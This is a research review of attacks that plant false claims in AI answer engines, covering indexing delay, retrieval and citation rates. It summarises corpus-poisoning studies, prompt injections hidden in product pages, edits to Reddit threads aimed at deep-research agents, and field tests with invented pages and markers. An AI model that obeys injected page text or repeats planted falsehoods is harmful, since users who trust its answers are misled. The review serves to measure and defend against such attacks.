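# Indexing delay, cost and persistence of attacks that plant false claims in AI answer engines

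## What must happen before an AI answer repeats a new page?

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the web and writes an answer from the pages it finds, usually with links to some of them. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and the Chinese assistants Doubao and Kimi. Conventional search engines instead return a ranked list and leave readers to weigh the sources themselves. Anyone can publish a web page to try to get a false claim into an engine's answers, without access to the model, the search software or the operator's computers. Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on how soon the claim appears in answers, how much it costs to plant and how long it stays.

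All of that depends on a series of steps between a page's publication and the answer, several of which can fail. These steps are easier to trace with an invented page. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues published 56 such pages as a test. One, about the 2026 Singapore Airshow, stated that small aircraft are always red because red stands out best in humid haze. It cited a "Prof. Benji Nato" and an "AeroColor Safety Study 2025", both made up. These inventions serve as markers, because if an answer about red aircraft mentions Prof. Nato, the name almost certainly came from the page.

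### From publication to the index

After a page is published, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) must learn its address from a link on a page it has already visited, a sitemap (a file listing a site's pages) or a notice from the publisher. Google divides the rest of the process into crawling, indexing and serving. Its crawler, Googlebot, downloads the page. Indexing software then analyses the content, determines whether the page is the main version or a duplicate of another, and stores it in a database called the index. In the serving stage, Google matches a user's query against the index. Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any page.

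According to Google's guide for site owners, AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and AI Mode draw on the ordinary Search index. A page qualifies for them only if Google has indexed it and may show it with a snippet, the short extract under a search result. The site must also be included in these features in Search Console, Google's control panel for site owners. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a switch there that lets owners opt out. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, notes that Google may index a page and still never link to it in an AI answer.

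### From the question to a list of pages

Once a page is indexed, someone still has to ask a question, and the engine may answer it without searching. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models with search available. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that answers from its training alone cannot repeat a new page. Obscure subjects help the attacker because the model has probably learned nothing about them, so there is more reason to search. Guerra and colleagues used this when choosing their subjects, keeping those for which ChatGPT ran a search and reported little or nothing.

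When the engine does search, it rarely uses the user's exact wording. In Google's version, called query fan-out, the model generates a batch of related queries that run at the same time. A question about a lawn full of weeds might produce "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed 651 questions about US home internet through the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded the searches. ChatGPT turned each question into about four keyword queries, which kept 43% of the question's words, and it added the current year to nearly a quarter of them. It also rewrote the question differently each time. Across two runs on the same day, only 2.7% of all the distinct queries and 15% of all the cited pages appeared in both. A single check is therefore weak evidence of whether a planted page works. The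 red-aircraft page might be missing from one answer and cited in the next, even if nothing on the web has changed.

The queries return a list of candidate pages, a step called retrieval. In the replay, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. All 22,315 addresses it cited were among those its own searches had returned. In logs of everyday use, however, Amani and colleagues found that about 5% of the addresses ChatGPT cited were absent from the recorded search results, and they attribute these to the model's memory. No existing model has a new page in memory, so the page must be retrieved before it can be cited.

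A high rank in ordinary web search is a poor predictor of retrieval. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, and 99% were missing from Bing's top 30. Even Gemini, which searches through Google, mostly cited pages outside Google's top 50. The replay used small models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and commercial questions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the consumer apps. Still, an attacker who finds a page in Google knows that Google has indexed it, but knows little about whether ChatGPT will retrieve it.

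### Reading, citing and using

An AI service can retrieve a page without its model reading it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put secret codes in test pages on their own servers and asked several services to quote the codes. OpenAI's software downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files, then rejected all four as unsupported. xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a long page. OpenAI's, xAI's and Anthropic's software all missed text that a page adds by running JavaScript. A visit in the server log is therefore weak evidence that a claim reached anyone.

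AI engines cite only some of the pages they retrieve. In conversations donated by 613 users, Amani and colleagues found that answers cited 1.8% of retrieved pages for Grok, 13.3% for ChatGPT, 19.9% for Claude and 34.1% for DeepSeek. Pages ranked higher in the engine's own list are more likely to be cited. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Part of this difference comes from reading order rather than merit. When they showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in every order, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

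An AI answer can cite a page without visibly using its content. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, planted posts about an invented concept and counted links and markers separately, starting from the day each engine first cited a post. Perplexity linked to the posts in 37.1% of 35 answers and reproduced a marker in none. Doubao linked to them in 85.7% of its 35 answers and reproduced markers in 65.7%. With only 35 answers, Perplexity's true marker rate could be as high as about 10%, but that is still well below the rate at which it linked to the posts.

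Engines also use pages without citing them. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and tested which pages supported each one. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the engine had retrieved but not cited. Those figures probably overstate uncited use, since a model may have learned a fact in training that a retrieved page also contains. Tests with invented facts avoid this problem, and in them uncited use looks much rarer. When Guerra and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, 1.0% of answers used the planted content without a link, 28.6% used it with a link, 1.4% gave only the link, and 69% contained neither.

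These two experiments define "cited" differently. Guerra and colleagues use it only for answers that include both the link and the content, and call a link alone "listed". Liu and colleagues count any link to a planted page as a citation. Many of those Perplexity answers would presumably count as "listed" under the stricter definition, unless the engine had used something from the posts other than the markers. A cite rate, the share of answers that cite at least one planted page, therefore measures exposure to the page but doesn't show whether the answer itself repeated the false claim.

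### Four routes into an answer

So far the page has come in through a search index, but an engine can know a page by three other routes, and they change at very different speeds. In a live fetch, the engine requests the page while it is writing the answer. It may instead reuse a stored copy from an earlier fetch, possibly one made for a different user. Or the model may have absorbed the text in training. OpenAI and Anthropic document separate programs for most of this:

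| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | About an hour at best, often days |
| Live fetch | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | At once |
| Stored copy | Kept from an earlier fetch | Kept from an earlier fetch | About 30 minutes (OpenAI) to a day or more (Anthropic) |
| Training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Months, with a new model |

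The crawler names come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the ages of stored copies come from Chen and colleagues. The one-hour figure is how long Doubao took to cite a paid batch of posts, the fastest case in Liu and colleagues' work.

Live fetching is quick, but the engine first needs an address, which it gets from the user or from a search result. Once a page is findable, an edit to it can reach answers within minutes. If no index holds the page, the engine can't find it unless somebody pastes in the link. Stored copies delay edits, which matters most when the edit is a correction. Training takes much longer, because a page enters only when the developer trains and releases a new model. The model can then repeat the claim without any search or link. These routes can overlap, as OpenAI states that it may use a single crawl for both search and training if a site allows both crawlers.

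Developers who build on these models can turn off live web access. OpenAI's search tool has live access by default, but a setting restricts it to cached and indexed material. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a Search operation, which returns titles, addresses and snippets from Amazon's own web index, and a Fetch operation, which returns saved page text. Neither uses the live web by default. One AWS example runs OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with these operations. The same model can therefore use different indexes, so the delay measured in a test of "GPT" can't be interpreted without knowing whose index the model searched.

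How much operators disclose about their indexes varies. Google says AI Overviews and AI Mode use its own index. OpenAI's crawler page describes OAI-SearchBot and doesn't mention an outside search supplier, so OpenAI may or may not use one. The *Bot reference* from Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, lists PerplexityBot as Perplexity's search crawler and Perplexity-User as its live fetcher. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary Mac browser, which makes it harder to spot. For the Chinese engines, citations offer a hint about the index. Liu and colleagues traced about a quarter of Doubao's citations to sites that belong to or are closely tied to its owner, ByteDance, more than 13 times the share those sites receive on other engines.

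### Data voids and generative engine optimization

Two ideas from older research describe how a publisher might improve the odds along this chain. The first is the data void, a search subject on which little or no reliable material exists, which Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd introduced in work on conventional search engines. Guerra and colleagues summarise five ways such voids arise: news breaks before reporters have written about it; someone coins a new term; an old term falls out of use while people still search for it; two phrasings of one idea lead to separate sets of pages; or a question is so loaded that reputable sources have never addressed it in those words. The red-aircraft page belongs to the first kind and attaches an invented fact to a real event.

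A void helps an attacker mainly at retrieval, where few other pages compete with the false one. This advantage applies only when people use the right words in their questions. In an example from Guerra and colleagues, a parent who asks whether the made-up supplement "Ulvexa" is safe for a child reaches the void, but one who asks which supplements are safe for children does not. Someone must first spread the name "Ulvexa", perhaps in a parents' forum. The experiments assume this has already happened, so their success rates apply to people already primed to ask.

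Generative engine optimization (GEO) is work done, often for pay, to make content appear in AI answers. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term for ways of rewriting a page so that answer engines give it more space. Adding citations, for instance, raised the visibility of pages ranked fifth by up to 115%, but they measured this on a fixed set of sources that had already been retrieved. Chen and Koudas studied the whole process, including retrieval. Among pages of one website, the features of a page explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, while how often and how high the engine's search returned the page explained 32%. The only content feature that held up in their tests was a close match between the page's title and paragraphs and the questions people ask. An attacker who invented the term people are asking about can get that match with almost no effort.

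### Delay, cost and persistence

Delay is the time from publication to the first answer that repeats the claim. It includes indexing latency, the wait until the page becomes searchable. Citation latency is the time from publication to the first citation. How much delay an attacker can tolerate depends on the void. A void around breaking news closes as soon as proper reporting appears, so a page that takes three days to enter an index may arrive too late to matter. The same delay would matter very little for a page about Ulvexa, because nobody else is writing about it.

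The cost of an attack includes the text, the account or domain that hosts it, and whatever it takes to keep the page findable. The price of a single page can mislead, because the attacker is paying for a share of the answers to a particular question, and most of the answers in Guerra and colleagues' tests made no use of the planted page.

Persistence is how long the claim keeps appearing after a given event, and the figure means little unless that event is specified. Deleting the page removes the source, though stored copies may survive. Exposing the falsehood leaves the page up but adds new pages that contradict it, which begin to fill the void. A claim may fade quickly after one of these events and slowly after the other. Persistence also affects the cost of an attack. The attacker pays once if the claim outlives its page, but has to keep paying to publish new pages if the claim drops out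 of answers within days.

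## What do laboratory poisoning attacks take for granted?

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, made a language model give a false answer of their choosing to 97% of the questions they targeted. When Guerra and colleagues published real pages on the open web, the planted content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. The two experiments started at different points between publication and answer. Zou and colleagues put their texts straight into the collection that the system searched, so no crawler had to find them. Other researchers give the text directly to the model, or add it to a search result before that result reaches the model. A success rate measures only the steps that can fail in the experiment, which in most laboratory attacks are the last one or two.

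### Direct insertion into the collection

Most of this research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. An answer engine is a RAG system that searches the web. Laboratory experiments usually use a fixed file of passages instead. Corpus poisoning means adding false or manipulative documents to the collection. Corpus write access is the assumption that an attacker can insert them directly. According to *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a common threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do) grants the attacker write access to part of the collection.

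In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked only the search step. They targeted dense retrievers, which turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers best match the question's. They took an ordinary passage and repeatedly swapped its words to bring its numbers closer to those of a whole group of questions. The resulting passage read unnaturally but could rank high even for questions they had not used to build it. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results.

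By that measure, a single passage among 2.6 million succeeded against the retriever Contriever on 84% of test questions. One passage succeeded on 1% of questions or fewer against retrievers trained on labelled questions and passages. With 500 passages, under 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions against every dense retriever tested. Fifty passages built from general questions also reached the top 20 results for 94% of questions put to a financial collection.

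Zhong and colleagues did not generate answers, so their results don't show that an answer would repeat a false claim. A single passage reached the top 20 for 84% of questions, but for only 11.7% when it had to carry a message, in this case an opening slogan about chemtrails. The attack also required access to the retriever's internal parameters, which an outsider who wants to influence a commercial engine doesn't normally have. Passages built for one retriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a similar one, and never on one from a different family or on ordinary keyword search.

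PoisonedRAG dropped that requirement and tested the answers themselves. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the retriever must select a planted text for the target question (the retrieval condition) and that the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition). They wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. In the version that assumes no knowledge of the retriever, the retrieval part repeated the question and the generation part was a short false passage written by GPT-4.

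They inserted five such texts per question into three collections and used Google's PaLM 2 to write the answers. The attack succeeded on 97% of questions in a collection of 2.7 million texts, 99% in one of 5.2 million and 91% in one of 8.8 million. In a further test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, the success rate was 94% to 100%. The size of the collection made little difference, presumably because very few other texts matched the exact question as closely as a text written for it.

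The experiment also favoured the attacker because the researchers inserted five texts per question, the same number the system retrieved. In the smallest collection, about 96% of the retrieved texts were therefore planted, and the model seldom received one that disagreed. When the system retrieved more than five texts, some were genuine and the success rate fell. The 97% mostly measures how a model answers when nearly all the retrieved texts support the same false claim. That is unusual on the web outside a data void, since an engine may consult many more pages per question.

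The wording of the question also mattered. Without the part of the planted text that echoed the question, success dropped from 97% to 69% in the smallest collection and from 91% to 57% in the largest, but it did not drop in the third. The attack also succeeded less often against an AI agent that could search several times before answering, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets of questions.

Later studies of direct insertion use fewer planted texts and more realistic conditions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, argue that earlier studies substantially overestimated how well their attacks worked, because real systems cut documents into chunks before indexing them, which can split a planted passage, and because users don't type the exact question the attacker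 prepared for. In their tests, slightly rephrasing the question could halve an attack's effectiveness. Zou and colleagues had found a smaller loss, with attacks still succeeding 79% to 93% of the time after GPT-4 reworded the questions.

Hu and colleagues then trained a model to write texts that survive chunking and rephrasing. These texts were up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at planting wrong facts under realistic conditions. A company that tests its system with the older attacks might therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. Even in this more realistic version, though, the target system takes in the attacker's document. Hu and colleagues corrected only the processing after that point.

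### Text already in front of the model

Two papers from 2024 studied a later stage of the attack, when a model is already reading the attacker's page. Both tested shopping recommendations using prompt injection, which means putting text in a page that the model may follow as an instruction. The products and models they attacked are now out of date, but the design is still common.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) state as a core assumption that the attacker can get text into the model's context, and they leave how to rank in search out of scope. They set up 50 pages on their own domain, listing invented cameras, books and news outlets. Because these pages would not have come up for an ordinary request such as "recommend the best book to buy", the researchers told Microsoft's Bing Copilot to look for the invented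 cameras on their domain, alongside real ones from brands such as Fujifilm.

Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without hidden instructions and 59.4% with them, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. Once Bing had been sent to the page, the instructions added about 25 percentage points. Even the 34.0% rate is weak evidence of how often Bing would recommend an unknown camera in normal use, because the request named the camera.

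They also ran one test with an ordinary search. They claimed in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page that GitHub was the only reliable source about their work. GPT-4 Omni and Perplexity both repeated the claim when asked about the laboratory. So hidden instructions could work through a normal search, but this page already ranked near the top for its subject.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, tried to get models to mention a product earlier in their answers. They gave models eight products at a time, awarding eight points to the one mentioned first and none to any left out. They then added an injection to the page of the lowest-ranked product in each category and measured how much of the possible improvement the product gained. A product that rose from an average of two points to five would have gained three of a possible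 six, or 50%.

The gains ran from 54% for Perplexity's Sonar Large Online to 96% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The 96% is a gain in position among products already supplied to the model, not the share of answers the attack changed. For the Perplexity test, the researchers hosted the altered pages on a real server but put the addresses in the prompt, so the engine did not have to find them.

Both papers also studied mainly one attacker at a time, although Nestaas and colleagues did test several competing attackers. Each seller gained by adding an injection, whatever the others did, but all the products lost recommendations as more sellers added them. This matters for commercial subjects, where a planted page may have to compete with other planted pages. *Needle-in-RAG* reports that recent benchmarks raise the same concern, finding that success rates for a lone attacker can mislead when several are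 active.

Researchers who test defences still start after retrieval. In *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), the attack replaces the whole text of a retrieved document and repeats the false passage up to ten times to strengthen its effect. This is a reasonable way to stress-test a defence, but it doesn't estimate how often a published page would be retrieved.

### Text added to real search results

A third group of experiments uses live search but changes the results before the model sees them. In *SafeSearch* (2025), an AI agent searches the web as usual, and the test software adds one generated, unreliable website to the results of its first search. The planted site competes with authentic pages, but the agent always receives it.

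*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) removed that certainty. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. The attacker in this study adds a comment or an edit to a page that such agents already use, such as a Reddit thread, rather than building a new page. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the addresses retrieved, and the agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 separate questions about comparing products.

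For each topic and agent, the researchers picked the user-written page that had come up most often. Their software edited the search results only when that page appeared, adding about 13 words to its snippet to recommend an invented product or service. They did not change the live web.

This design measures exposure, when the search returns the altered page to the agent, separately from mention, when the report names the invented entity. With Co-STORM, exposure happened in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the entity in 50.6% of those, so the attack succeeded in 30.7% of all runs. The overall success rates were 37.1% for STORM and 21.7% for OmniThink.

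In a second test, Co-STORM received a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, and the share of reports that recommended the invented compound fell from 30.7% to 10%. Nearly all of that fall happened in search, where the altered page reached the model 21.5% of the time, down from 60.6%. When the page did reach the model, the chance of a mention fell only slightly, from 50.6% to 46.5%.

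The subject of a false claim also affects how often a model repeats it. After exposure, the agents repeated the false claim about an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of cases, but the one about an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical about unknown cryptocurrencies.

Several conditions still favoured the attacker. The researchers chose target pages from the agents' own search records for the same questions. They also assumed that the comment had survived moderation, that the search engine had recrawled the page, and that the new words would appear in a snippet of about 25 words. In a further test, they relaxed the snippet condition by adding a longer passage to the end of complete Reddit threads, and the agents still named the entity in 30% to 53% of cases after exposure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge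 that they did not test indexing delay or moderation.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, by then an old and small model, to write all the reports, and they did not attack any commercial product. However, they counted the sources that two commercial products cited for the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. An edited Reddit thread may therefore have a fair chance of reaching Gemini's reports but almost no chance of reaching OpenAI's.

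### The whole chain as a product of probabilities

In the remaining experiments, researchers published real pages and waited for answer engines to pick them up. Guerra and colleagues published one page per data void, and Liu and colleagues posted from ordinary accounts on public platforms. Their results cover every step from publication to answer, but only for the obscure or invented subjects they chose.

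The four kinds of experiment fit a single formula. For a page that reaches answers through a search index,

P(repeated by time t) = P(indexed by t) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(used | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". The multiplication is valid because each event requires the one before it. If the attacker edits an existing page, "indexed" means the index holds the new wording. Each kind of experiment fixes some of these factors at 1.

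| Starting point | Work | Indexed | Retrieved | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct insertion | Zhong and colleagues | Assumed | Tested | Not tested |
| Direct insertion | Zou and colleagues | Assumed | Tested | Tested |
| Text in front of the model | Nestaas and colleagues; Pfrommer and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Tested |
| Text added to live results | Zhang and colleagues | Assumed | Tested | Tested |
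| Real publication | Guerra and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Tested |

The assumed steps can greatly reduce an attack's chance of success. Suppose a false text changes the answer 90% of the time once a model has retrieved it. Suppose also that the engine's index has a 20% chance of holding the page when somebody asks the question and, if it does, a search has a 30% chance of returning it. The probability that the answer repeats the claim is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054, or 5.4%. The 20% and 30% are invented for illustration.

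In this example, a more persuasive text would hardly help the attacker, because the result would rise only to 6% even if the model always used the text. Doubling the chance of indexing would raise the result to 10.8%. If the attacker could wait until indexing was certain, the result would reach 27%.

The 90% rate is also high for a live engine. PoisonedRAG reached such rates with a context full of planted texts. Zhang and colleagues' agents read mostly genuine results, and they named the invented entity in 38% to 51% of cases after exposure to one altered snippet. With 50% instead of 90%, the example gives 3%.

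Combining factors from different experiments is also risky. A page on an established site may enter an index sooner and be more likely to rank well, so the retrieval rate for such pages would overestimate the rate for a page on a new domain. The chemtrails test shows a similar problem, since text that carries a message may be harder to retrieve than text written only to rank well.

### What the laboratory can still show

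Laboratory attacks are useful even though they skip steps. If a real page never appears in an answer, an outside observer often can't tell whether the engine failed to find it or the model received it but didn't use it. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by giving the text directly to the model.

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) used this approach on AI agents that look for security flaws. They wrote false guides to 11 hacking challenges and first gave them to the agents directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some false claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, but both models accepted others. The researchers then put the guides into a private copy of a collection of 8,651 security write-ups and let the agents search it. When an attack failed there, the agent had often retrieved the false guide but rejected it. In one challenge, for instance, the program's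 code contradicted the guide. The agents tended to accept claims about outside software that they could not inspect. The researchers had removed correct write-ups from the collection where necessary, which created something close to a data void.

Laboratory rates also set an upper limit on overall success. An attack that works 60% of the time after retrieval cannot succeed more than 60% of the time overall, because the planted text must be retrieved first. This limit applies only to the text, model and competing sources tested. Hu and colleagues' better-written texts outperformed earlier attacks, and a page in a data void may face less competition from other sources than a planted text did in the laboratory.

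Even in laboratory tests, a single success rate can cover different outcomes. Zou and colleagues' system answered 70% to 83% of the target questions correctly before any attack, so some of their successful attacks replaced one wrong answer with another. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) proposes keeping four matched answers for every question to show whether a defence prevented an error or introduced one.

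Direct insertion is most plausible for collections that the public can write to. Zhong and colleagues point to open platforms such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But their own Wikipedia test added texts to a downloaded copy from 2018, where no editor could remove them.

Private collections fit the assumption better. Zou and colleagues mention an insider who adds false texts to a company's internal database. If a company's assistant searches its staff wiki or customer messages, an employee or customer may be able to add a document without going through a search engine. The chance of indexing is then close to 1, unless the company quarantines new documents for a time. The chance of retrieval may also be high, because few other documents cover the same point. But a rate measured on Wikipedia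 passages may not apply to technical manuals or legal files. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats a collection's subject as the main variable in its security, partly because the subject affects how hard planted texts are to detect.

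## How soon after publication does a false claim appear in answers?

Some answer engines cite a new false page within a day, others take between three days and a week, and some never cite it. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who planted posts on public websites in April 2026 and asked ten engines about them every day. Guerra and colleagues also published real pages, but they waited ten days before asking any questions, so they measured a success rate rather than a delay.

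### Daily questions to ten engines

Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese engines: Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. To choose where to publish, they put 120 questions to each engine in March 2026 and recorded 17,211 citations. For each engine they picked the most-cited site where they could open an account and post. Some engines had the same top site, so the list came to nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube, the Chinese portal Sohu and the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

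They posted one article on each of three subjects to each of nine platforms, 27 in all. The first subject was an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The second was an invented split keyboard that supposedly reduced wrist pressure by 62.3%. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added an invented report containing a made-up statistic. Before publishing, they checked that the engines had no information about the concept, the keyboard or the report. Then they asked each engine five questions about each subject once a day.

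If the day of publication is Day 0, the engines first cited a post on these days:

| Engine | Invented concept | Opinion | Invented product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | Day 1 | None | Day 1 |
| Google AI | Day 1 | None | None |
| Grok | Day 1 | None | None |
| Perplexity | Day 1 | Day 1 | None |
| Wenxin | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| ChatGPT | Day 4 | None | None |
| Kimi | Day 4 | None | None |
| Yuanbao | Day 7 | None | None |
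| Qwen | None | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| DeepSeek | None | None | None |

"None" means no citation in the first seven days. Most of the first-citation days are inferred from how many answers Liu and colleagues counted for each engine. They counted five answers a day, starting on the day of the first citation, so 35 answers point to Day 1 and 20 to Day 4. An entry could be off by a day if a few answers are missing. For ChatGPT and Wenxin, the inferred days fit the researchers' description of a slower build-up on Days 3 to 5.

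Eight of the ten engines cited a post about the invented concept within a week, four of them on the first day. Only three did so for each of the other two subjects, the opinion and the keyboard. No engine had a fixed delay. Qwen cited the opinion and keyboard posts on Day 1 but did not cite the invented concept at any point in a longer, 15-day run.

The researchers asked once a day, so "Day 1" covers delays from minutes to about 24 hours. Doubao cited one paid batch of posts within an hour.

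An engine may first cite a page late because it couldn't find the page earlier, or because it found the page but cited others instead. For ChatGPT, the first explanation is much more likely. Once it started citing the concept posts, it cited them in 35% of answers. If it had been equally able to find them from the start, the chance of 15 answers in a row without a citation would have been about 0.2% (0.65^15).

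Wenxin's delay on the opinion subject is harder to interpret. From Day 5 it cited those posts in only 2 of 15 answers. At that rate, it would fail to cite them in 20 straight answers about 6% of the time, so it may have been able to find the posts earlier. Both calculations are rough because they treat answers as independent, and one engine's answers to five similar questions on the same day are not independent.

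Exposure also kept growing after the first citation. Doubao's daily count of links to the concept posts rose to 34 by Day 10. That is nearly seven links per answer, which is possible because a single answer can cite several of the nine posts.

### Why one experiment gives both 17.5% and 62.9%

Liu and colleagues report that 17.5% of one set of answers and 62.9% of another cited a planted post.

The lower figure covers all 1,004 answers the researchers collected on the three subjects in the first week, of which 176 cited a post. The higher figure covers only answers about the invented concept, starting for each engine on the day of its first citation. Of these 205 answers, 129 cited a post. The higher figure therefore excludes every answer from Qwen and DeepSeek, which never cited the concept, and the first six days of answers from Yuanbao.

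The same calculation gives 16 of 85 answers for the opinion subject and 31 of 85 for the keyboard. Together the three subjects have 176 citations in 375 answers, or 47%. The number of citations is the same as before, but the denominator no longer includes 629 answers without a citation. So about two-thirds of the gap between 17.5% and 62.9% comes from starting the count at the first citation, and the rest from choosing the most successful subject.

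The 62.9% figure estimates how often an engine cites the posts once it has started citing them. It is somewhat too high, because each count starts on a day that must include at least one citation. Estimating the risk to a user in the first week requires all the answers about the concept, whether or not the engine had started citing the posts. The schedule called for 350 of these answers, which would make the rate about 37%.

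Over the whole week, 75 of the 1,004 answers (7.5%) contained a marker, less than half the number that cited a post.

### Ten more inventions

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten new invented subjects, including a toy, a television show, a theme park and a midnight soymilk stall. They published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and the programming site CSDN, and asked all ten engines three questions a day for a week. The test succeeded for nine of the ten subjects, with the first citation on Day 1 for four and on Day 2 for five. The exception was an aroma storage box, whose name the engines apparently misread.

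Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. The cite rate is close to the 37% estimated for the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so that result was probably not a fluke. The marker rate is much closer to the cite rate than it was in the first experiment, perhaps because it is hard to describe a non-existent soymilk stall without using the invented details.

A subject counted as a success if any of the ten engines cited a post or repeated a marker even once during the week, which is an easy standard to meet. If each engine independently had only a 20% chance of citing a post on the first day, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The one- or two-day delay is the shortest of ten delays, so an attacker who cares about one particular engine should expect a longer wait. Of the 100 combinations of subject and engine, 49 produced a citation within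 the week.

DeepSeek again cited nothing, as it has for 13 subjects in a row. The sample is still small, and an engine that cited one subject in five on average would miss all 13 about 5% of the time. In the March survey, DeepSeek also spread its citations more widely than any other engine. Its 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of its citations, compared with 70.8% for Wenxin, so it may be less likely to cite a post placed on a few popular platforms.

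The repeat experiment also gave the attacker an advantage. Liu and colleagues used the three platforms that had worked best in the first experiment, and the engines already often cited all nine platforms in that experiment. An attacker who posted elsewhere would probably do worse.

### Fifty-six pages after 25 days

Guerra and colleagues instead created one page for each of 56 data voids in business, health, law, politics and technology. They put 20 of the pages on a website more than six years old and the other 36 on new sites. They submitted 21 of those 36 to Google by hand and left search engines to discover the remaining 15.

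Google indexed the pages on the old site and the submitted pages within 48 hours. The AI companies' crawlers took ten days to reach the old site, and the researchers could not monitor crawler visits to the new sites. The researchers started questioning ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro only after those ten days.

The researchers repeated the questions daily because the answers kept changing. For each model, they compared every page's status (cited, merely listed or absent) with its status in the previous run. On Day 25, more than 80% of the pages had kept the same status on all three models, and the researchers used that day's answers as their result. Each model answered a neutral, an excited and a sceptical question about every page, for a total of 504 answers. The planted page affected 156 of them, or 31%.

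The timetable gives little information about how quickly pages became available to the engine. A page that appeared on Day 25 could have been available on Day 3, before anyone had asked the engine a question. Statisticians call this interval censoring, which means that an event happened between two dates but the data don't show when. The ten-day wait for AI crawlers doesn't establish the delay either, because Gemini searches through Google, which had already indexed 41 of the pages by Day 2. Gemini might have been able to cite some of them more than a week before the first question.

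The results had not fully settled by Day 25. Over the last five days, between 23% and 34% of the pages changed status at least once, depending on the model.

The success rate also depends on whether it is measured by answer or by page. Although 31% of answers were affected, 33 of the 56 pages (59%) appeared in at least one of their nine answers. The page about red aircraft at the Singapore Airshow appeared in eight of its nine answers; six used its content and two only linked to it. Of the 23 pages that never appeared, 15 were the ones on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google.

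Only 27% of the 149 answers that included planted content expressed any doubt about it, for example by noting that no official source confirmed the claim.

### Tests by search marketers

Shorter and less formal tests have had more influence on the popular idea of how fast these attacks work. *The AI Slop Loop* describes one that Lily Ray ran in January 2026. Ray is a consultant in search engine optimization (SEO), which means making websites rank higher in search results. She published a blog article about a Google ranking update that had never happened, and added that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza".

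Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented the update as real, although her site was the only source for it. When she asked about the pizza, the AI Overview repeated that detail too and connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. The story also appeared quickly in ChatGPT's answers, but with a note that it did not match Google's formal announcements.

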